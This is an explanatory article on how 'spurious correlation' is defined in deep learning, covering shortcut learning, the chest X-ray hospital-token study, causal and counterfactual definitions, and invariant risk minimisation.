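# Spurious correlations in deep learning: statistical definitions and developers' expectations of relevance

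## Features, labels and the two questions asked of a correlation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one between two variables neither of which causes the other. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of computing that fits large neural networks to data, use the term more broadly. They often call a correlation spurious because they did not want a model to use it, as when a model relies on the grass behind a cow or a mark in the corner of an X-ray. The two usages overlap a good deal, so they are easy to confuse. Seeing where they differ requires knowing how a model comes to use a correlation.

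### How training selects features

The usual case is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A developer collects examples, such as photographs of animals, and attaches a label to each one, which is the answer the program should give. A feature is any property of the input that could help with the answer, such as the outline of the animal, the texture of its coat or the colour of the ground. The developer does not specify which features the network should use. The network starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings, called parameters, and a training program gradually adjusts them so that the network's answers move closer to the labels.

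"Closer" has an exact meaning here. For *n* examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, training looks for a function $f$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

as small as it can. The symbol $\ell$ stands for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, so the whole expression is the average error over the training set. The procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write the background of a picture into the notation as a third quantity beside the input and the label. It turns up in their description of the data and nowhere in the loss. If the background tracks the label closely and is easy to learn, training will tend to favour it, whatever the reason for the match. Hill and colleagues, whose experiment *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts, trained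 a network to predict from X-rays of people's knees which of them avoid refried beans. It managed this with moderate accuracy.

The field's stock example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs that mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network classifies by the landscape and fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

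Some invented numbers show why the formula leads to this result. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass, 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand, and 16 per cent of the animals are too blurred or distant to identify by shape. A rule that uses shape, and guesses at random when the shape is unclear, errs on 8 per cent of the pictures. A rule that uses only background errs on 5 per cent. A rule that uses shape where it can and background for the rest errs on 0.8 per cent, assuming blur is equally common everywhere. This combined rule has by far the lowest average error, even though it will label a blurred cow on a beach as a camel.

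In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe how a commercial image recogniser labelled three photographs of cows. It labelled one in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another beach picture its most specific animal label was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence. For the main experiment, which was much larger, they trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19 per cent of new pictures from the same ten places and 41 per cent from nine other places with much the same animals. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8 and 20 per cent. The error still more than doubled at the new places, so the scenery can hardly be the entire explanation, and lighting,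 camera type and viewing angle changed as well.

### Many functions fit, and the developer wants one of them

Before using a model, developers normally check it by splitting their data at random, training on one part and holding back the other as a test set. This detects a network that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that identifies cows by the grass around them, since the cows in the test set stand on grass too.

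Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on a test set from the same source. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it succeeds on the training data and similar data by using a feature the developer did not intend. They add that a convolutional network, which treats every part of an image alike, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Since the data fit all three rules, the network's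 design determined which one it learned.

Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds (Bell and Wang, 2026, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models for images, language and medical records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters. The resulting models scored about equally on held-back data but behaved differently on tests of conditions they might meet in use.

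The problem with stars and moons differs from the one in the cow arithmetic. A rule based on shape loses no accuracy on stars and moons, but training doesn't favour it. With blurred cows, a model that ignores the background loses accuracy on the training distribution, meaning the probabilities of inputs and labels occurring together in the setting the training data came from. D'Amour and colleagues cite a medical case of the same kind, in which doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate function for those photographs has to use the ink, and better optimisation won't change that.

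The intended function is the rule from inputs to labels that the developer wants the model to learn. Developers rarely write it down. Bell and Wang describe developers who know what the function should do (turn a picture of a cow into the word "cow") but have only a loose idea of how. Geirhos and colleagues think that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why it is learned from examples. Few developers have decided, for example, whether a cow classifier may use the rest of the herd, or the grass when fog hides the animal, so part of the intended function is still undefined.

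### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) extended the discussion to medicine in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Other writers have often retold their study, sometimes inaccurately.

The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient-care network. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2 per cent of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent at Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random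 image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two figures usually quoted from the bottom row are 0.931 on pooled images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana, a new hospital. They are correct but a little misleading, because the same network reached only 0.733 within NIH alone and 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, so it did no worse at Indiana than within either training hospital. The unusual figure is 0.931, which comes from the pooled images. Recognising the hospital helps only when the images are pooled, because an image from Mount Sinai is much more likely to show pneumonia. Zech and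 colleagues found that a rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the pooled set.

They then varied the pneumonia rates directly, which gives better evidence. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia at 5 per cent overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 per cent and NIH 0.1 per cent, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the widening gap is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a feature.

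The metal token comes from another part of the study, in which Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. That network's heatmaps, which colour the regions that push a network towards its answer, highlighted a small metal token that technicians place at the corner of the field of view. Zech and colleagues showed that the token identifies the hospital, and that information about the hospital helps pneumonia models. They did not show that a pneumonia model used the token, although Ye and colleagues write that pneumonia networks rely on these tokens, and Bell and Wang give much the same account. A pneumonia model would not have needed the token, since most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

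More recent results are mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them elsewhere. For one network, the average AUC over shared diagnoses fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. The cut-off score for reporting a disease transferred badly. At Stanford, that network detected under 1 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42 per cent at NIH. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy X-rays, and every existing model they tested changed its estimates for other diseases too. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since the generator often enlarged the heart when asked for something else. The hospital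 also remains easy to identify from other kinds of medical image. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), De Jong and colleagues examined ten large networks for tissue slides and, for nine of them, could identify the medical centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

Bell and Wang list four possible complaints about a pneumonia model that relies on the token: the token is irrelevant to the task, the model will fail at new hospitals, no physician would diagnose pneumonia that way, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. People who object to the token probably have all four in mind, but a model can have one of these faults without the others. For instance, Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine we may want a model to outperform humans, in which case diagnosing differently from a physician is not a fault in itself.

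### Why they go together, and whether the model may use it

The word "spurious" also conflates two questions: why the feature and the label go together, and whether the model may use the feature. The first is about the world that produced the data, and its answer is the same whoever builds the model. The answer to the second depends on what the model is for and where it will run. All four combinations of answers occur.

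| | The model may use the feature | The model should not use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **One causes the other** | Drought, to predict a poor harvest | A chest drain, to find an untreated collapsed lung |
| **Neither causes the other** | The brightness of the night, to predict the tide | The metal token, to diagnose pneumonia |

Drought and the token are easy cases because the two answers agree. Bell and Wang's tide example is harder. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not change the brightness, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But the moon's cycle is regular, and a model that predicted tides from the brightest light of the night might do fairly well.

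The chest drain is the opposite case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest to let the air out, so the illness causes the tube to be there. But the model is meant to find patients who haven't been treated yet. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relies on tubes could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient because there is no tube. They also note that such a model may generalise well, since the practice is common everywhere.

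The danger is real, but its size varies between models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The newer model they tested had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812, though some of the drain labels were wrong. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays partly by pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected a problem.

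Whether a model should use a feature depends on the model's purpose as well as the data. A hospital that wants to count the collapsed lungs it treated last year has good reason to let a model look for drains, even though the feature, the label and the causal link between them are the same as before.

Researchers define a "spurious" correlation in three main ways: as one that is not causal, one that fails on other data, or one that the developer did not want the model to use. Those who hold these different views disagree about whether data alone can show which feature is spurious, whether a model should ignore such a feature, and whether tests built on developers' expectations agree with one another.

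## The view that spurious means not causal

The view that a spurious correlation is a non-causal one comes from statistics. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with developing the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century. Both men also worried, for different reasons, about correlations that looked sound but weren't.

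### Skulls and weddings

Pearson introduced the phrase "spurious correlation" in 1897, in a paper about measuring organs. Anatomists often compared skulls by ratios, such as breadth divided by length and height divided by length. Pearson showed that sharing a denominator makes two such ratios correlate even when the underlying measurements are uncorrelated.

For example, separate coin tosses could decide whether each of *x*, *y* and *z* is 10 or 20, so that no two of them are correlated. When *z* is 10, the ratios *x/z* and *y/z* are each 1 or 2. When *z* is 20, they are each 0.5 or 1. Dividing by the smaller *z* makes both ratios larger, so their correlation over the eight equally likely combinations is 9/19, or about 0.47. Among the four combinations with the same *z*, the correlation is zero.

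Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives Pearson's general approximation. Write $v$ for a measurement's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If the three measurements are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two ratios is roughly

$$\frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2+v_z^2)(v_y^2+v_z^2)}}$$

This comes to 0.5 when all three coefficients are equal. An exercise in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses Pearson's figures for real skulls of 3.89 per cent for breadth, 3.50 for height and 3.24 for length. If we shuffle the measurements so that each skull combines the breadth, height and length of different people, the formula still gives about 0.43. A correlation of that size in unshuffled skulls is therefore not, by itself, evidence about how skulls grow.

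Pearson also used "spurious" for correlations in mixed populations. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes him as saying that when groups with no correlation of their own are combined, the correlation that appears "may properly be called spurious". The pooled chest X-rays from two hospitals with different pneumonia rates are such a mixture.

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell. Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) reports a correlation of 0.9512 between them. By the ordinary test of significance, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one. Yule imagined an enthusiast who would explain both trends by the progress of science, but he rejected this explanation. He called the correlation "simply a fluke" and expected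 it to disappear over a much longer period.

Yule traced the fault to the test, which assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Marriage customs and death rates drift, so 46 successive years provide much less evidence than 46 random draws would. To show how misleading this can be, he took two identical sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. For stretches of up to nine-tenths of a cycle, the correlations furthest from the true value of zero were the most common.

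Even in statistics, "spurious" has never simply meant "temporary". Yule expected the correlation in his example to vanish as data accumulated, but the one in Pearson's example will persist as long as the variables are divided by the same denominator.

### Seeing and intervening

Statisticians now usually name two sources of non-causal correlation, coincidence and confounding. In coincidence, the variables are unrelated in general but happen to match in the data at hand. In confounding, a third variable affects both. Statisticians distinguish both cases from causation by intervention, which means setting one variable from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. If X causes Y, then setting X should change Y. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them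 does not stop the rain.

*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes a medical case in which children who sleep with a night light are more often short-sighted, though the light does no harm. Short-sighted parents are more likely both to install a night light and to have short-sighted children. In the paper's model, the correlation between the light and short sight is 1/3, but intervening on the light has no effect on short sight.

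In an invented example, half of 1,000 children have short-sighted parents. Of these children, 80 per cent sleep with a night light, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Half the children of short-sighted parents become short-sighted, as do a tenth of the others, whether or not they have a light. Of the 500 children with a light, 400 have short-sighted parents, so 210 become short-sighted, compared with 90 of the 500 without a light.

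| | Short-sighted, with a light | Short-sighted, without a light |
|---|---|---|
| Parents choose the lighting | 42% | 18% |
| A coin toss decides the lighting | 30% | 30% |

Pearl's notation keeps the two rows apart. $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be *x*, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of Y when someone sets X to *x*. With parents' eyesight *U* as the only confounder, the two are

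$$P(Y \mid X=x)=\sum_u P(Y \mid x,u)\,P(u \mid x), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X=x))=\sum_u P(Y \mid x,u)\,P(u).$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The first uses $P(u \mid x)$ because a light in the bedroom is evidence about the parents. When a coin flip decides whether the light is on, the light is not evidence about the parents, so the second formula uses the ordinary frequency of *U*, $P(u)$.

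A researcher who has only the top row, with no record of the parents, cannot tell whether night lights damage eyesight. If they did, the figures could still be 42 and 18 per cent, and collecting data on a million more children would not help. *Spurious Correlation* (Simon, 1954) makes this point in general form. To find out whether a correlation is genuine, a researcher has to add variables and equations, and then assume enough to determine the quantities in this wider system. The correlation is genuine if the two original variables are causally related in that system.

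Deciding whether a correlation is spurious requires causal assumptions as well as data. When families are grouped by the parents' eyesight, the correlation between light and children's eyesight disappears within each group. The same thing could happen if light were causing the damage. Suppose light spoiled children's sleep and poor sleep spoiled their eyes. The correlation would then disappear among children who slept equally well. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. We distinguish them by assuming that lights can affect a child's sleep but not the parents' eyesight, and that assumption has to come from outside the data. So although the statistical definition is exact, two columns of data aren't enough to tell whether a correlation is spurious.

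Calling a correlation spurious also doesn't imply that it is useless. Bell and Wang's example of the tide and the night sky has the same structure as the night lights example, with the phase of the moon as the confounder. Floodlights over a harbour would not raise the tide, so $P(\text{tide} \mid do(\text{light}))$ equals $P(\text{tide})$, but $P(\text{tide} \mid \text{light})$ is still a good basis for prediction. The relation is nonlinear because tidal range peaks at both new moon and full moon, so a large range occurs on either a very dark night or a very bright one.

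### Counterfactual invariance

Few papers in deep learning define spuriousness causally; Bell and Wang counted 12 out of 287. Those that do must explain what it would mean to intervene on a photograph or a paragraph. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine a classifier that reads patients' notes from several hospitals and predicts the diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how common the disease is and in how their doctors write, so the hospital confounds style and diagnosis, and the classifier relies on formatting. Their intervention would change the hospital while holding the patient's true condition fixed.

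Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let *Z* be information that should not influence the prediction, such as the hospital. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been had *Z* been *z*, with all else the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values *z* and *z′*, apart from cases with probability zero. A classifier of medical notes would have to give the same diagnosis to the note a doctor wrote and to the one the doctor would have written for the same patient at another hospital.

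Nobody has that second note. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that any invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and they found that the pattern depends on which way the causation runs. Their two main examples are both about reviews:

- **The text causes the label.** Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. The developer wants the prediction of helpfulness to ignore whether the review is positive or negative. If a confounder links sentiment and votes, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of sentiment overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$.
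- **The label causes the text.** A critic forms an opinion of a film, gives it a number of stars and writes a review to match. The developer wants the prediction of the stars to ignore genre. Here the output must be independent of genre among films with the same number of stars, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

The film example shows the reason for the difference. If fans of romantic comedies rate generously, a predictor that gets the stars right will give romantic comedies higher scores on average, and forcing the averages to match would make its predictions wrong. Selection, where the data collection method creates the association, can also change which condition applies. For instance, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies might reach that number while only excellent horror films do.

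Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a widely used language model. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever predictions broke one condition or the other. In the training data for the helpfulness task, sentiment and label agreed in 30 per cent of cases. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance on test data where sentiment and label agreed in 80 per cent of cases. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave better accuracy on shifted data, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. In a task where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

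This is good evidence that the remedy depends on the direction of causation. It is weaker evidence about which correlations are spurious, because someone has to choose *Z* first. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and they leave the analyst to decide whether genre, for example, is fair evidence of sentiment.

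Veitch and colleagues' condition can also rule out real causes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and shoppers may find longer reviews more helpful. Length then causes helpfulness, but sentiment affects length, so a predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore length. Veitch and colleagues accept that the condition can discard information that is useful in every setting.

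### When a person supplies the label

If the remedy depends on the direction of causation, a developer needs to know that direction, which is hard to determine for labelled photographs. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) infers the direction from how the data were produced. The label is an effect of the text when people annotate existing text, and a cause of it when someone writes to express an opinion they already hold.

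Whether a photograph of a cow causes its label or the label causes the photograph depends on what "label" means. If it means the animal, the label causes the image, because the cow in front of the camera caused the pattern of pixels. If it means the word "cow" that an annotator typed after looking at the pixels, the image causes the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the same disagreement about handwritten digits, where a writer intends a seven and draws it, and a reader then sees the marks and records a seven.

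There is some indirect evidence for the first reading, in which labels cause images. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) argues that extra unlabeled images can help with classification if labels cause images, but should not help if images cause labels and the process that produces the images is independent of the process that labels them. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that they usually do help. The argument depends on that independence assumption, though, and annotators agree with the facts so often that the two readings rarely give an image different labels.

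The grass behind the cow can be spurious and still be a cause of the label. Suppose the label is the word the annotator types, and the picture is edited to replace the grass with sand. If the animal is clear, the annotator still types "cow", so the grass was not a cause. But if the animal is a brown blur, the annotator may have typed "cow" because of the pasture and might have typed "camel" on seeing sand, which would make the grass a cause of the label in the full statistical sense.

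Arjovsky and colleagues reasonably suggest that causation holds between the things the camera captures, not between pixels. But even if the label is taken to be the animal itself, grass may still cause cows to be present, because farmers keep cows where there is grass to eat. If a stretch of desert were turned into pasture, cows might well be brought there. On the strict definition, the field's standard example of a spurious correlation is therefore arguably not spurious, and researchers who call it spurious must have some other objection to it.

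Benchmark designers can avoid this difficulty by choosing which backgrounds go with which class. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, defines a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class although neither causes the other. It calls such a feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of that class.

### Predictive but not necessary

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studies concept probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to detect a concept such as "horse". It counts a correlation as spurious when the feature helps to predict a concept but is "not causally necessary" for that concept to be present. Although this wording is causal, being necessary for a concept is a different requirement from causing it.

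They first trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Next they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the concept, and trained a second probe with those images as the positive examples. On new images, the second probe was right 74 per cent of the time on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes also pointed in similar directions within the network. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

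The result is a serious warning against trusting a probe just because it is accurate. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the experiment involved no intervention on the images. Some of the false alarms for "horse" may have been images of cows, in which case the second probe could have learned to detect legs and flanks as well as fields and fences. Necessity is also a stricter test than causation, and causal theory measures it separately, as the probability of necessity. For example, a visible mane is not necessary for a picture to contain a horse, since the photographer may have stood behind the horse, but few people would call the mane spurious.

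### Why non-causal correlations may break first

The best reason for a developer to care about causes, even when all they want is accurate predictions, comes from an idea about how the world changes. Schölkopf and colleagues call it the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. A causal model breaks the joint distribution of several variables into one piece for each variable, given its direct causes:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i).$$

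Each piece stands for a mechanism. The hypothesis is that a modest change in circumstances usually alters only a few mechanisms. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds that if we break up the same distribution in a non-causal order, a change to one mechanism tends to alter many pieces.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates this with a child's ball track. The child places a ball at some height, X, and a light barrier measures its speed, Y. An older child tends to choose higher starting points, which changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$, because the track is the same. Changing the distribution of speeds, $P(Y)$, while keeping $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed would be much harder, because someone would have to alter both the child's habits and the measuring equipment in ways that happened to match.

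As a rough calculation, suppose each mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of changing between one setting and the next, independently of the others. If X causes Y without confounding, $P(Y \mid X)$, which is used to predict Y from X, is itself a mechanism and stays the same 90 per cent of the time. If Y causes X, then by Bayes' rule $P(Y \mid X)$ depends on two mechanisms, the frequency of Y and the way Y produces X, and both stay the same 81 per cent of the time. If a confounder causes both X and Y, $P(Y \mid X)$ depends on how common the confounder is, how it affects X and how it affects Y, and all three stay the same 73 per cent of the time.

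The night lights example shows the weakness, because what a light predicts can change without any change in how children inherit poor eyesight. If the proportion of short-sighted parents fell from half to a fifth, with everything else unchanged, the rate of short sight among children with lights would fall from 42 to 30 per cent. If shops started giving every family a night light, having one would no longer predict anything.

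How far this can be relied on depends on whether changes really are sparse, which researchers still mostly assume. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two settings less than half the time. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies causal models to social surveys, builds in a prior expectation that few mechanisms will shift.

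Mechanisms also change at very different rates. The three astronomical mechanisms behind the tide and the night sky will outlast any classifier, but some causal links are short-lived. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, describes a collection of news stories about Brazilian football clubs in which a player's name is a good predictor of the club. The link is causal, since journalists write the name because he plays there, but it lasts only until he transfers.

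### Prediction without causes

The obvious objection to the causal view is that many good predictors are not causes. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves note that the number of storks in a European country predicts its human birth rate reasonably well. Feder and colleagues observe that any correlation is admissible when the aim is accurate prediction. A model that had to ignore every non-causal association would often have very little information to use, because the causes of an outcome frequently go unmeasured.

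Defenders of the causal view can reply that prediction differs from intervention. Someone who has lost a country's birth records might sensibly estimate births from the number of storks, using $P(Y \mid X)$. A government that wants to increase births needs $P(Y \mid do(X))$, and breeding more storks will not increase them. Calling the correlation spurious is a warning against using it to intervene, but it can still be used for prediction as long as conditions stay the same.

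This reply is sound, but most classifiers are used to estimate something rather than to change it. A radiologist uses a pneumonia model to find out which patients are ill. For that purpose, the lack of a causal link between the illness and the metal token in the corner of the X-ray does no harm in itself. The model's reliance on the token becomes harmful if the token and the illness are no longer correlated at another hospital.

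## The view that spurious means failing on other data

Many researchers define spurious correlations by that kind of failure. They call a feature spurious if its relation to the label holds in the training data but not where the model is later used, regardless of why the two were correlated. By this definition, the metal token is spurious for a pneumonia model used at a new hospital, but the brightness of the night is not spurious as a predictor of the tide, because the moon's cycle keeps the two correlated. Bell and Wang found this concern with generalisation in 126 of the 287 papers they classified, more than any other concern.

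### Two formal definitions

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. They write $y$ for the label and $\mu^{\text{train}}$ and $\mu^{\text{test}}$ for the distributions in training and in later use. The two parts must satisfy

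$$\mu^{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y)=\mu^{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad \mu^{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y)\neq\mu^{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

For pictures of cows, the left equation requires cows to have the same mix of shapes in both settings, and the right one requires them to stand on grass more often in one setting than in the other.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the split by conditional independence instead. Their input $z$ has parts $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$ are the two distributions:

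$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

The sign $\perp$ means independence, and the stroke through the first one negates it. So in training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, while in deployment it carries no such information.

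These definitions can conflict. Suppose that 95 per cent of cows stand on grass in training and 80 per cent in deployment, with camels and sand in the same proportions. Grass is spurious by Barsbey and colleagues' definition, because the proportion changed, but not by Tanaka and colleagues' definition, because it still helps to identify an animal too blurred to recognise by shape.

A different problem arises when the label is more common in one dataset than in another. If a shadow on the lung appeared in 80 per cent of pneumonia X-rays and 10 per cent of others at every hospital, it would be a core feature by Barsbey and colleagues' definition. But at a hospital where 34.2 per cent of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the Mount Sinai data, 81 per cent of patients with the shadow would have the disease. Where the rate is 1.2 per cent, as in the NIH data, only 9 per cent would. The shadow would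 be much weaker evidence of pneumonia at the second hospital because the disease is rarer there, even though pneumonia produces the shadow equally often at both.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues, who devised the example of the cow and the camel, require a feature to be stable in what it predicts. Informally, they call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. They look for evidence of this with invariant risk minimisation, a method that uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years.

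Developers usually discard such evidence. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, a standard set of small images, came from different writers working under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar, and a model trained on the result can't learn which patterns hold from one writer to the next. If developers keep the environments separate, they may notice that 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, which suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

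The method starts from a goal. Let $R^e(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The developer wants $f$ to have a low

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f),$$

which is its loss in the worst of all the environments it might meet, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) The developer has data only from a smaller set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$.

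A numerical example shows how two environments can help. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. $Y$ is $X_1$ plus random noise, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ is about $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ in the first environment and $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$ in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both.

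Dropping $X_2$ raises the average squared error from 0.91 to 10 in the environment with variance 10. But a new environment might set $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, and then any rule that puts weight on $X_2$ would be badly wrong. Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone still works under every such change.

To extend this to images, Arjovsky and colleagues divide the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into a summary, and a classifier $w$ turns the summary into an answer. The predictor is invariant if a single $w$ is the best possible one in every environment at once. For the usual loss functions, this means that

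$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for any environments $e$ and $e'$ and any summary $h$ that occurs in both. Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, so inputs with the same summary must have the same average label everywhere. The lung shadow fails this test, since 81 per cent and 9 per cent are different averages.

Invariance isn't enough by itself. In the numerical example, a rule that ignores both quantities and always predicts zero is invariant too. The full method therefore looks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

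$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sign $\circ$ means that $w$ acts on the output of $\Phi$, and "arg min" is the set of classifiers with the lowest loss. This is hard to compute, because each condition is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the conditions with a penalty in a practical version called IRMv1:

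$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and its output is multiplied by $w$, which is fixed at 1. The term with $\nabla$ measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. If scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the model is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty grows. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to average accuracy.

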